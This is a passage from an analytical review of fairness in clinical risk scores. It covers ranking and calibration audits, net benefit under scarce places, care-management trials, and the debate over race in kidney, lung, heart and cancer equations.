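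Treatment can distort an audit, just as a care programme distorts its own target. Neher and Wolfson therefore compare predictions with an estimate of what would have happened under a standard treatment. That estimate is fairly reliable in a trial that assigns drugs at random, but much less so in routine care, where doctors choose treatments for reasons they may not record.

A health system could apply the same search to distance from a clinic or missed appointments, even if its score does not use them. It would need an outcome that does not depend much on access, such as death.

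Wang and colleagues focus on ranking, which decides who gets a place when there are too few. Their measure takes one person from group a and one from group b, and asks how often the score ranks the person from group a higher when that person has the event first:

P(R_i > R_j | T_i < T_j, i in a, j in b),

where R is the score and T is the time until the event. Comparing accuracy separately within each group cannot reveal that a score ranks one whole group too low, whereas this measure can. Wang and colleagues prefer it to calibration for scarce care, on the grounds that a perfectly calibrated score could still have the order completely wrong. That goes too far, since people with higher calibrated scores do have the outcome more often. But a score that gave everyone the average risk would be calibrated and no use for ranking.

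A gap on this measure does not prove that a score is biased, either. In the first example, a similar calculation for a yes-or-no outcome compares a patient in need from one group with a patient not in need from the other. The score ranks the patient in need higher 85% of the time if that patient is from group B, but only 69% if from group A (counting ties as half). The score is perfectly calibrated, and the gap arises because more people in group B are in need.

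Audit methods also need testing on data in which the right answer is known. Roy and colleagues created artificial patients for 16 diseases, with built-in gaps by income, insurance, access to care and other social factors. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in sensitivity or in the false positive rate, whichever was larger. Setting a separate cut-off for each group reduced this gap in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating each group separately improved calibration more but reduced the gap in only 19 runs, which is consistent with the impossibility results.

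The researchers also tested a tool that diagnoses the cause of a gap by checking whether the score relies on inputs that stand in for social disadvantage. It gave the right answer in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers gave it the wrong list of stand-ins, it missed all 48 cases in which the model's use of such inputs was the cause, and gave no warning. In practice, auditors have to draw up that list themselves, and if they leave out an input such as the number of past appointments, they could wrongly conclude that a score does not depend on access.

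## Who gains and who loses when places are limited

An audit can show that a score ranks some patients too low, but moving them up costs other patients their places if the service can't expand. The colorectal cancer score gives an idea of the numbers. Adding race raised the Black share of flagged people from 66.1% to 74.4%. In a programme with 1,000 places, Black patients would go from 661 places to 744 and White patients from 339 to 256, so a net 83 places would change hands. In general,

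net places moved = number of places × change in the group's share.

White patients would lose about a quarter of their places, and the number of places for Black patients would rise by about an eighth. The number of people who swap could be higher than 83, because swaps within a racial group don't change the group's total. For example, the race-adjusted score gave family history almost no weight for Black participants, so some Black patients with a known family history may have lost places to Black patients without one.

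Switching risk scores changes who gets a place, even when the switch isn't meant to correct for unequal access. *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* (Dorr, Ross and colleagues, 2021) compared the risk ratings that six Oregon practices gave their own patients with a standard Medicare score. Of 40,342 patients, about 7% were high-risk by both methods and about 20% by only one.

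### How much a swap matters

Patients who swap places usually had scores close to the cut-off, so their predicted risks differ little. The expected number of extra cases on the list is

number of swaps × (average risk of those who gain places − average risk of those who lose them).

About 1.4% of people in the colorectal cancer study developed the disease within ten years. Suppose the people who gain places have an average risk of 1.4% and those who lose them 1.2%. Then 83 swaps would bring 83 × 0.2% = 0.17 more people who develop cancer onto the list, or one for every 6,000 places. The gap in risk is unlikely to be much wider, because a Black participant's odds under the race-adjusted score are at most 38% above those of an otherwise identical White participant, so only people within that margin of the cut-off would gain or lose a place.

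This reasoning fails when the original score was badly wrong about need, because two patients with nearly the same predicted cost can differ greatly in how ill they are. At the 97th percentile of the commercial score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, each Black patient who replaced a White patient would have about one more chronic condition than the patient replaced. A new target can also move up patients who were far below the old cut-off, such as someone at the 80th percentile for cost and the 99th for illness. The gain from finding that patient could be large.

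### Net benefit

Counting extra cases ignores the harm to people whom the service flags unnecessarily. Net benefit puts the two on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome (true positives), FP is the number who do not (false positives), n is the number of patients in total and p is the cut-off risk. *Preparing for the bedside*, a paper on predicting postpartum depression, describes the first term as the expected benefit and the second as the expected harm.

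The weight p/(1 − p) comes from assuming that the service set its cut-off, p, at the risk where flagging a patient does as much good as harm on average. A patient at that risk has a chance p of a benefit B and a chance 1 − p of a harm H. The expected benefit equals the expected harm, so pB = (1 − p)H, which gives H/B = p/(1 − p).

Take the earlier example of 100 patients, in which the score flagged 16 people who had the outcome and 16 who did not. If the cut-off is 10%, an unnecessary flag does one-ninth as much harm as a correct one does good, and

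net benefit = 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.142.

A net benefit of 0.142 is equivalent to finding 14.2 cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. Flagging all 100 patients would find all 20 cases, but the 80 false alarms would reduce net benefit to 0.111.

When the number of places is fixed, every extra true positive replaces a false positive, and the change simplifies to

gain in net benefit = extra true positives / [n × (1 − p)].

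If a correction replaced two of the 16 wrongly flagged patients with two who had the outcome, net benefit would rise by 2/(100 × 0.9) = 0.022. When places are limited, p should still be the risk below which the help isn't worthwhile for the patient, which may be well below the risk at which places run out.

### The value of including race

A correction can greatly improve predictions but do little for the average patient. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) compares two risk scores for type 2 diabetes, using survey and laboratory data on about 18,000 US adults. Both scores used age and body mass index, and one also used race and ethnicity. The race-blind score was badly calibrated. Among Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes.

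Even so, most people were on the same side of the 1.5% screening cut-off with either score: 84% of Asian adults, 93% of White adults, 96% of Hispanic adults and 97% of Black adults. If a screening test costs $100, including the patient's time, adding race was worth about $1.50 per person on average.

The same researchers and their colleagues extended the analysis to three more diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025). They started with recommended scores that include race, then averaged over race to make race-blind versions. The heart disease and breast cancer data came from a national health survey, and the lung cancer data came from a screening trial with about 54,000 participants. The last two columns of the table give benefits per 10,000 people, before subtracting any costs. One unit of benefit is the value of treating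 or screening one person who has the disease.

| Disease and decision | Cut-off | Same decision with or without race | Benefit of the race-blind score | Extra benefit from race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer: preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer: CT screening | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The algebra explains why the last column is so small. If the cut-off t is the point where benefit and harm balance, flagging someone whose true risk is r is worth

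r(1 − t) − (1 − r)t = r − t.

Someone with an 8.5% risk gains only 0.01 units from a statin when the cut-off is 7.5%. For heart disease, about 2% of decisions changed and the average gain was 2.0 per 10,000. That is about 0.01 units per changed decision, so the people affected were typically about one percentage point from the cut-off.

However, one group can gain much more than the average. In the diabetes study, Asian adults gained about $7.77 each, five times the average, while Black and Hispanic adults gained almost nothing. Coots and colleagues estimate that about a million Asian American adults have a race-blind predicted risk of 1%. At a true rate of 2%, about 20,000 of them have diabetes, but none of the million would be recommended for screening under the race-blind score. Under the study's assumptions, screening all of them would be worth $40 per person after costs, or $40 million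 in total. Across the three diseases in the later study, the largest gain for any racial group was 17 per 10,000.

Adjusting a risk score can change many decisions. When Kerlikowske and colleagues removed race from a breast cancer score, the share of Black women classified as intermediate or high risk fell by 34 percentage points. Many of those women's scores must have been close to a cut-off.

Coots and colleagues imagine that statins are so scarce that only the riskiest quarter of people, those with a risk above 12%, can have them. Including race in the risk score would then give Black patients an extra 80 units per 10,000, on top of 533 from the race-blind score. People just above 12% have far more to gain from a statin than people just above 7.5%, so getting or losing a place matters more to them.

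But much of a group's gain under rationing comes out of other patients' benefits. If a patient with risk r₁ takes a fixed place from a patient with risk r₂, the total gain is

(r₁ − t) − (r₂ − t) = r₁ − r₂.

If a statin goes to someone at 13% risk instead of someone at 11%, the first patient gains 5.5 percentage points' worth of benefit and the second loses 3.5, for a net gain of two. The risk at which a statin's benefits and harms balance, here 7.5%, does not affect the net gain because it is subtracted from both patients' risks. An average for the whole population would show only the net gain, which is a good reason to publish gains and losses for each group as well.

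These estimates all assume that the race-adjusted scores are accurate. Coots and colleagues warn that adding race could make the errors worse where label bias causes the apparent difference in risk.

### Whether care management works

Patients gain from a place only if the programme helps them. A well-known care management programme in Camden, New Jersey, sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to people who were frequently hospitalised. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme group were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the usual-care group. After adjustment, the programme group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher, so a modest benefit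 is still possible.

The share of the programme's patients with a hospital admission fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but it fell by a similar amount in the control group. Without that group, the programme would have looked very effective. People enrolled when they are at their worst tend to improve anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Correcting for poor access could bias a before-and-after comparison in the opposite direction. If the correction brings in ill people who rarely see doctors, their visits may rise once they get help, which would make a useful programme look harmful.

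Later trials have also been discouraging. *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* (Duru, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) included 93,379 adults and found no difference over a year in emergency visits, hospital admissions or total cost. *Health mediation does not reduce the readmission rate of frequent users* found that mediation did not reduce readmissions among people in precarious living conditions who often went to emergency departments. However, *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials in suburban California, rural Tennessee and urban Philadelphia found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays.

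This evidence does not show whether care management would help the patients whom an access correction adds. The Camden trial enrolled patients during a hospital admission, required at least one other admission in the previous six months, and excluded uninsured people. The planned Dutch trial described in *Hotspotters Project* requires at least two uses of acute care in the previous year. Someone who stays at home when ill would not qualify for either trial. That person might benefit more than a frequent hospital patient because they have not yet started basic treatment, or less because whatever keeps them from the clinic also keeps them from the programme.

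### Choosing patients by expected benefit

A service can rank patients by how much the programme is expected to improve their outcomes, rather than by their risk. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, tried this with data on 10,672 people from two trials that randomly assigned patients to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 mmHg or below 140 mmHg. The researchers estimated each person's benefit from the lower target using a causal forest, a method that searches for combinations of characteristics associated with larger or smaller treatment effects.

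Treating everyone with an expected benefit above zero cut cardiovascular events over three years by an average of 9.36 percentage points, compared with 1.65 points from treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg. The model estimated that about 79% of people above 130 mmHg benefited. Nobody can observe an individual's benefit directly, and the paper calls for further validation. The comparison was with a blood pressure cut-off rather than a full risk score, and it did not hold the number of treated patients fixed.

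Sheth and colleagues tested selection by benefit in a working programme for Medicaid patients in Washington State. The study included 9,266 adults in the top 30% of predicted risk. From September 2024, one group of clinics ranked these patients by how much care management was likely to reduce their emergency visits and hospital stays, while the other clinics continued to rank them by risk. Staff did not know which method had produced their list.

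The benefit and risk rankings had only 20.4% of patients in common in their top thirds, which is no more overlap than would be likely between two unrelated rankings. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking favoured people with newer illnesses, recent problems such as losing reliable access to food, and trouble getting an insurer to pay for medicines. The risk ranking favoured people with many chronic illnesses and heavy past use of hospitals. So ranking by benefit may pick up some patients with poor access even though nobody designed it to.

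Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected, about half the expected rate of 187.5. There are reasons to doubt that reordering a list had such a large effect. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. Only 31% of patients had any contact with the service. The estimated reduction among them was 208.4 visits, which accounts for about 64 of the 92.4 across the whole group. The two estimates come from separate analyses and need not match exactly, but the remainder suggests that something besides the service differed at those clinics.

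The estimated reduction was 106.1 visits for White patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 64.7 for Black patients. The intervals overlap widely, so Sheth and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no clear evidence of a racial difference.

Selecting by benefit could also shut out people with poor access. Shadmi and Freund use the term "care sensitivity" for the likelihood that preventive care will succeed, which depends on whether patients are willing and able to take part and whether the programme can ease their needs. They warn that a model could treat poverty as a sign that a patient will not follow advice, and so pass over the most vulnerable people. A patient with no transport may be expected to benefit little from a clinic-based programme but a lot from home visits. The ranking therefore depends on what the service offers, and a model trained on a programme that suited people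 with cars will tend to select them.

Social circumstances can affect the benefit of ordinary medical treatment too. *The High-benefit Approach* describes an analysis of one of the blood pressure trials in which the effect of intensive treatment among Black participants varied depending on whether they lived alone.

### Who can take up the offer

Flagging a patient leads to help only if the patient accepts it and the service can reach them. In Camden, 809 of the 1,442 eligible patients recruiters found (56%) consented to join the trial. Of the rest, only 127 refused outright. Another 427 gave no final answer when a recruiter approached them, and 79 could not consent, for example because they were asleep or had gone home.

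Staff also struggled to keep to the programme's schedule, which was to visit patients at home within five days of discharge and get them to a doctor within seven. They managed both for only 28% of patients. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute the delays to patients' lack of stable housing or a telephone, their mental health and addiction problems, and a shortage of doctors' appointments. Several of these are access problems that the programme was meant to help patients overcome.

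Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the Camden data to see whether the programme had helped people who were likely to take part. They predicted engagement from information that staff had collected before random assignment, so they could compare similar patients in both groups. Among the 156 people most likely to engage, 19.0% of the programme's patients returned to hospital within 30 days, against 31.2% of the control group. At 180 days, the figures were 53.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers examined several outcomes and subgroups, and some of them worked for the Camden Coalition, which ran the programme, so the result is worth following up but does not prove that the programme works.

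The people most likely to engage had fewer of the problems that make care hard to reach. Only 3.8% were homless, compared with 9.8% of all participants, and none had been arrested in the previous six months, compared with 6.0%. But 77% had not finished high school, compared with 46%, so a developer who used low education to predict poor engagement in Camden would have been wrong.

Differences in take-up can undo part of a correction. Suppose 83 places move to patients with poor access, 30% of whom enrol when called, and 60% of the patients they replaced would have enrolled. The service gains about 25 enrolments and loses about 50. It can offer the 25 or so additional unfilled places to the next people on the list, but if those people have better access, the enrolled group will have changed much less than the flagged group.

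Published enrolment figures rarely show whether this happens. The figures from the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied cover enrolment under the original score, not a corrected one. Sheth and colleagues report similar engagement under both of their rankings but do not separate patients by how easily they could get care. To find out, a health system that corrects its score would need to count offers, acceptances and completed visits separately for patients with good and poor access.

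### Flagging more people or adding places

A service can avoid displacing anyone by lowering its cut-off, but most of the people it adds may not need the help. In the Oregon practices, on average, at most about a third of high-risk patients had the hospital stay, repeated emergency visits or high costs that the ratings were supposed to predict. Dorr and colleagues could check this only for the 3,381 patients with reliable outcome records.

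A false alarm that leads to a phone call wastes some time, but one that leads to a scan, a biopsy or a drug can harm the patient. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome*, a study of patients after surgery on an artery, reports, for example, that at a 20% cut-off, using the model gave a net benefit of 6.7 per 100 patients, while treating everyone gave −4.0, which is worse than treating nobody.

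Flagging more patients without hiring staff also reduces the help each patient gets. The Camden programme made an average of 7.6 home visits per patient. If it had taken on 15% more patients with the same staff, the average would have fallen to 6.6, and patients would probably have waited longer for the first visit.

Adding staff as well as flags avoids this problem. In the example of 1,000 places, about 83 more would let the newcomers in without removing anyone, at the cost of roughly 630 extra home visits at Camden's rate. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, provide a way to compare that expense with the cost of a better score. They define the prediction-access ratio as

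PAR = improvement from adding places / improvement from better prediction,

where improvement means a rise in the share of the worst-off people whom the service finds. A service should add places if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better score, is less than this ratio.

Suppose a service wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population and can screen a fifth of it, using a score that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. In the paper's basic model, where outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, the service finds about 44% of the people it is looking for. Improving the score so that it explains 45% of the variation raises that share to about 54%. Doubling the places with the original score raises it to about 69%. The gain from doubling the places is about 2.4 times the gain from improving the score, so doubling is better value unless it costs more than 2.4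 times as much.

Improving a score's predictions does more to find the worst-off than adding places when the score explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes, but most existing scores are in between. The researchers found a similar pattern in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), which considers total welfare instead of the share of the worst-off found, also derives conditions under which expanding a programme is better than improving its predictions.

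Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that false alarms do no harm, so these results apply less well to health care when they do. The basic model also assumes that the score's errors are random. If a score predicts cost, the first new places go to the patients with the next-highest predicted costs, and ill people with low bills may be too far down the list to benefit. In that case it makes sense to change what the score predicts before paying for more places.

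### Measuring health after a correction

Obermeyer, Zink, Chiang and their colleagues all used past records to estimate who would be flagged, and did not follow patients after a health service began using a corrected score. In Auckland, where the adjustment was in use, the review panel had no data to measure benefit or harm. The figures for kidney patients measure the waiting time returned to them, not transplants or survival.

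The Medicaid study in Washington State comes closer, because it followed patients after clinics changed their ranking. But it tested a ranking by expected benefit, not a correction for access, and it measured acute visits. Fewer visits can mean that patients were healthier or that ill patients stayed away. Deaths, or blood tests offered to everyone on the list, would be better measures of health.

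A trial would also need to be large, because a correction changes who gets only some of the places. Suppose that 83 of 1,000 places go to different patients, and that the programme prevents ten more readmissions per 100 of these patients than it would have among those they replaced. Averaged across all 1,000 places, the benefit would be 0.83 percentage points. The Camden trial, with 800 patients, had the statistical power to detect a difference of 9.6 percentage points.

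## The dispute over which adjustments are appropriate

Without trials that follow patients' health, people argue about corrections partly on principle. Some want to remove race from clinical scores altogether. Others would keep it where it makes up for faulty data, at least until better data exist. A third group would replace it with a direct measure of access or deprivation. A fourth wants scores to predict as accurately as possible and would pursue fairness through policy, funding and outreach. These positions overlap, and someone can consistently want race removed from a kidney test but kept in a cancer score.

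### Two patients with the same test result

The heart failure model gave two patients with the same test result different severity estimates because people in one patient's group tend to reach care later, a result that is awkward for every side of the dispute.

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black patients have the same test result, and 20 of the White patients and 50 of the Black patients struggled to reach care. Those who reached care easily have an average severity of 0.50. Those who struggled average 0.75, because they tend to arrive later in the disease and one test doesn't fully show how far it has progressed. A programme flags anyone with an estimated severity of at least 0.60.

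| Patients | Number | Estimate without race or access | Estimate using race | Estimate using access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, easy access | 80 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| White, poor access | 20 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Black, easy access | 50 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Black, poor access | 50 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Each estimate is correct on average for the people it groups together. But the score using neither race nor access flags nobody, the one using race flags all 100 Black patients and no White patients, and the one using access flags 70 people, 20 of them White.

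### The case for taking race out

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) made the best-known case for removing race adjustments in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a review of 13 clinical algorithms that used them. They objected that developers had found a correlation between race and an outcome and put race into the formula without asking what caused the correlation. Advisory Board's *Widely used algorithms could disadvantage black and Hispanic patients, study finds* describes one example, a calculator for the risks of vaginal birth after a caesarean. The study behind the calculator found higher risk among women who were unmarried or uninsured, but the calculator left out marital status and insurance and instead assigned a higher risk to Black and Hispanic women. Jones argued that better analysis could trace many apparent effects of race to poverty and social class.

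Race is a poor guide to biology because genetic ancestry doesn't match the usual racial categories well, as KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* points out. Yet including race in a formula can make differences between racial groups look biological. If doctors learn that smaller lungs are normal for Black patients, they have less reason to ask whether polluted air or poor housing damaged those lungs.

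Vyas and her co-authors suggested asking whether robust evidence supports an adjustment, whether a plausible mechanism explains the difference, and whether the adjustment would relieve inequities or worsen them. They did not call for a blanket ban. The American Medical Association's position also leaves room for using race. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the association wants to end the misuse of race in algorithms and redress the harm, and a related movement supports "reparative" uses that treat race as a social category. Restoring Black kidney patients' lost waiting time was a remedy of this sort.

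More and more specialties and hospitals are giving up tools that adjust for race, according to KFF's brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026), but the work can be slow. In its first two years, a programme run by New York City removed race from one of its three priority algorithms across seven health systems. The California Health Care Foundation blames such delays on divided responsibility among clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers, and warns that AI tools could spread the old adjustments further.

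In the example, removing race gives all 200 patients an estimate of 0.59. People with identical results get identical treatment, and nobody has to tell a patient that their race changed the number. However, the programme misses all 70 patients who struggled to reach care. Lowering the cut-off for everyone would include them, but it would also add 130 patients who are less ill.

The best reply to critics of race adjustment is that removing race from a formula doesn't remove racial differences in the outcome. When Kerlikowske and colleagues removed race from a breast cancer risk score, it predicted far too few advanced cancers among Black women. Including race can correct such an error without assuming that the difference is biological.

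Both sides can cite evidence because the adjustments work in different directions. The older kidney and lung equations made Black patients look healthier, while the cancer scores and the older heart equations raised their estimated risk. A higher estimate can get a patient a scan or a drug, but Jones warned that a surgeon who sees a 20% higher risk of death might not offer the operation.

### Kidney equations

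Removing race from kidney equations mostly helped Black patients qualify for specialist care. *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (Diao et al., 2021) calculated that dropping the race multiplier would raise the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%.

The effect on transplant lists was easier to see. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reported that the race-based calculation had delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. According to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area agreed to drop race from four tools, and 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list after the switch to a race-free kidney equation. DELCO Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments in Clinical Decision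 Support Tools* (2024) reported that 63 of them received a kidney during 2023. Some of the 63 might have had a transplant that year anyway, and the change didn't increase the supply of kidneys.

A lower estimate can also prevent a patient from getting treatment. Doctors are not supposed to prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug, to people with estimated kidney function below 30. Removing the 1.16 multiplier from the older equation would lower a Black patient's estimate from 33 to about 28, and the patient would no longer qualify for the drug.

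Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed the new race-free equation, found that it reversed the direction of the typical error for Black participants and increased the error for everyone else. They compared estimates with measured kidney function, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The older equation was typically 3.7 units too high for Black participants and 0.5 too high for everyone else. Deleting its race multiplier made it 7.1 units too low for Black participants. The new equation was 3.6 units too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for everyone else.

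For Black patients, the new equation's error is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction. This helps people waiting to join a transplant list but is worse for those who need a full dose of a drug. Inker and colleagues found much smaller differences between the groups when they added cystatin C, a second blood marker of kidney function. This is the strongest example of better data making the race term unnecessary.

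*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported in October that health systems have adopted the new equations unevenly. Adoption has been slower in drug decisions, and in June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates there too.

### Lung function and cancer surgery

A lung function test measures how much air a person can blow out and compares it with the amount expected for someone of their age, sex and height. Older equations predicted lower amounts for Black patients. If a Black man blows out 2.0 litres in the first second and an older equation predicts 2.5, he has 80% of the expected amount. If a race-neutral equation predicts 2.8, the same breath is 71% of the expected amount, and his lungs look worse.

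*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) projected that race-neutral equations would increase the number of Black people classified as having one type of lung impairment by 141% and reduce the number of White people with that classification by 69%. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. The race-neutral and race-based equations predicted symptoms, use of health care and death about equally well. The change would move benefits between groups without clearly improving predictions, much as adding race did in the colorectal cancer score.

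Removing race correction from lung function tests could work against Black patients with lung cancer who need surgery. Surgeons often treat early lung cancer with a lobectomy, which removes a whole section of the lung, so they check that the patient can manage with what remains. Bonner and colleagues (2023) studied 515 African American patients who had lung cancer surgery at Michigan hospitals. For the 473 whose test results were race-corrected, race-neutral equations would have lowered those results by about 9%.

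The researchers then asked 225 surgeons about a hypothetical patient, randomly showing each surgeon either race-corrected or race-neutral test results. Of the surgeons who saw the race-corrected results, 79.2% recommended a lobectomy, compared with 52.8% of those who saw the race-neutral results, which were lower.

The surgeons were answering questions about an imaginary patient, and in a clinic they could order more tests or choose a smaller operation. The study also can't show which recommendation was better. If the race-corrected results hid real damage, some patients had riskier operations than their surgeons realised. But if those results predicted recovery reasonably well, using the race-neutral ones would deny some Black patients their best chance of a cure. Bonner and colleagues' findings are a good reason to revise surgical cut-offs when the equations change, since surgeons learned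 to use those cut-offs with the old numbers.

### Heart equations

Switching to PREVENT, a set of heart-risk equations that don't use race, would make many people ineligible for statins, including many Black patients. Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024) applied the old and new equations to a national sample of US adults. Average estimated ten-year risk fell from 8.0% to 4.3% overall and from 10.9% to 5.1% among Black adults. Under the cut-offs then in use, the number of adults eligible for statins would drop from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

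Diao et al. (2024) projected that the changes in eligibility for statins and blood pressure drugs could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. A larger share of Black adults than of White adults would be affected.

Most of this fall in estimated risk can't be the result of removing race. PREVENT also uses newer data and newly fitted equations, and the older equations were known to overestimate risk. Anderson and colleagues' figures imply that estimated risk fell by 53% for Black adults and 46% for adults overall, so the additional fall for Black adults is modest compared with the general one. Guideline writers could also offset the general fall by lowering the cut-off, without putting race back.

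People disagree about whether losing eligibility for statins is a harm. The earlier KFF brief listed the older heart calculator among tools with possible harms because it might lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. Critics of PREVENT worry that it could lead doctors to prescribe too few statins to Black patients. For an individual, the harm depends on their true risk. Taking an unnecessary statin is a nuisance, but a patient who needed one and never got it could have a heart attack.

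### Keeping race until the data improve

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson; Khor and colleagues; and Kerlikowske and colleagues all defend keeping race in particular cancer scores. Their best argument is that when a race-blind score is known to underestimate a group's risk, its patients are missing out on screening now, and the better records that would fix the problem may be years away.

A risk score that leaves out race can still be unfair. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health and Healthcare* (Tipton, Leas, Flores and colleagues, 2023), a US government evidence review, covers 17 studies of how 18 algorithms affected disparities. Thirteen of the algorithms were associated with maintaining or worsening disparities. Only four of the 18 used race or ethnicity, so at least nine of those 13 did not. Three studies of algorithms that the review classed as using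 race or ethnicity found that disparities fell.

Three studies examined scores that did not include race and that hospitals might have used to ration intensive care in a crisis. The scores overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with White patients, so a plan that favoured the patients most likely to survive would have given Black patients too low a priority.

Most of the studies in the review by Tipton and colleagues applied an algorithm to old records rather than measuring what happened in practice. The review also dealt separately with the race-adjusted kidney and lung equations, which Tipton and colleagues say had perpetuated or worsened disparities. It therefore isn't a clean comparison of scores with and without race. Their list of strategies for reducing bias includes both adding race and removing it, which fits the evidence better than a general rule for or against using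 race would.

In the example, selecting patients by race flags the 50 Black patients who struggled to reach care, but it also flags 50 Black patients who reached it easily and misses 20 White patients who struggled. If the programme had only 70 places and drew them at random from the 100 Black patients, about half the places would go to people who had reached care easily.

Opponents also doubt that an adjustment introduced as temporary would be removed. Kidney researchers introduced a race multiplier in 1999, and a replacement did not come until 2021. A developer could meet this objection by naming the missing data that the race term makes up for and setting a date to test whether the term is still needed. That would be harder for the colorectal cancer score, because poorly recorded family histories explain only a small part of its race term and nobody has established what explains the rest.

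### Measuring access directly

If a score uses race as a proxy for access to care, the obvious improvement is to measure access directly. The Digital Medicine Society, which publishes a guide for hospitals removing race from their tools, gives a similar answer to the concern that removing race makes scores less precise. It argues that individual care should rely on the most relevant factors rather than broad racial categories.

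The example strongly supports this view. The score that uses access to care flags all 70 patients who struggled to reach care and nobody else. It gives the same score to a Black patient and a White patient who have the same test result and had the same difficulties reaching care. A doctor can also explain why two patients' scores differ without mentioning race, for example by saying, "You had to wait eight months for this test, so we think your disease may be further along than it looks."

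The example assumes that the health system knows which patients struggled to get care and that access explains the whole racial gap in severity. In practice, few clinics ask patients about access to care, and neither the deprivation index in PREVENT nor the social factors in the colorectal cancer study fully accounted for the racial differences. Where a gap remains, a score that adjusts only for access will still underestimate risk for some groups.

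A risk score needs a sound prediction target before developers add access to care as an input, because adding it to a score that predicts cost tends to lower the scores of the people it was meant to help.

### Leaving fairness to policy

The fourth view is that a preference for fairness should change how an organisation uses a risk estimate, but not how a developer produces it. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018) make the theoretical case for this in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that a college, for instance, should predict applicants' grades as accurately as it can, using race if race helps, and then set different thresholds if it wants a more diverse class. Thoma and colleagues made a similar argument against equalising the error rates of Scotland's emergency admissions score.

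An accurate risk estimate has more than one use. If a health service builds its fairness goals into the score, nobody can tell whether a patient's 12% means a 12% risk or an 8% risk that was raised for fairness. Keeping the estimate separate from those goals lets the public see how much priority a group gets and debate it.

A race-free score can also narrow a racial gap when it ranks patients by something close to need. The review by Tipton and colleagues describes a study of the Lung Allocation Score, which US hospitals used to rank patients for lung transplants. Before the score was introduced, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Other changes in care may have contributed. The figures also exclude people who never got onto the list, and much of the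 harm from poor access would fall on them.

In the example, a service that took this view would use whichever estimate proved most accurate and spend its money on the patients whose estimates were least certain. Offering more tests would help, because with enough results the patient's group would hardly affect the estimate, and how to adjust for it would hardly matter. But the service would have to pay for the tests and get people to come in for them.

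A weakness of this view is that someone has to choose what a "purely predictive" score predicts. The commercial care-management score accurately predicted cost, so a hospital could have defended it as pure prediction and promised to deal with fairness later. Outreach may also never be funded, in which case the score's ranking alone determines who gets help.

### Scarce places and shared decisions

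The GUIDE statement (*Guidance for Unbiased predictive Information for healthcare Decision-making and Equity*, 2024) is the most developed attempt to define when race belongs in a risk score. A panel of 14 experts with varied backgrounds agreed on its 31 items over five rounds of deliberation. The panel accepted that race is a social construct, but held that predicting an outcome differs from explaining its cause, so a variable can help predict an outcome without causing it.

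The statement emphasizes the kind of decision that the score supports. In a shared decision, a doctor and patient use the estimate to choose a treatment that is available to anyone who would benefit. If including race makes the estimate more accurate, the patient is better informed and nobody else loses. For example, a score that underestimates a Black woman's risk does not help her decide whether to have extra breast imaging.

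When a service rations care, accuracy matters, but it doesn't settle who should get help. A service that uses race to decide needs to justify that policy to the people who lose by it as well as those who gain.

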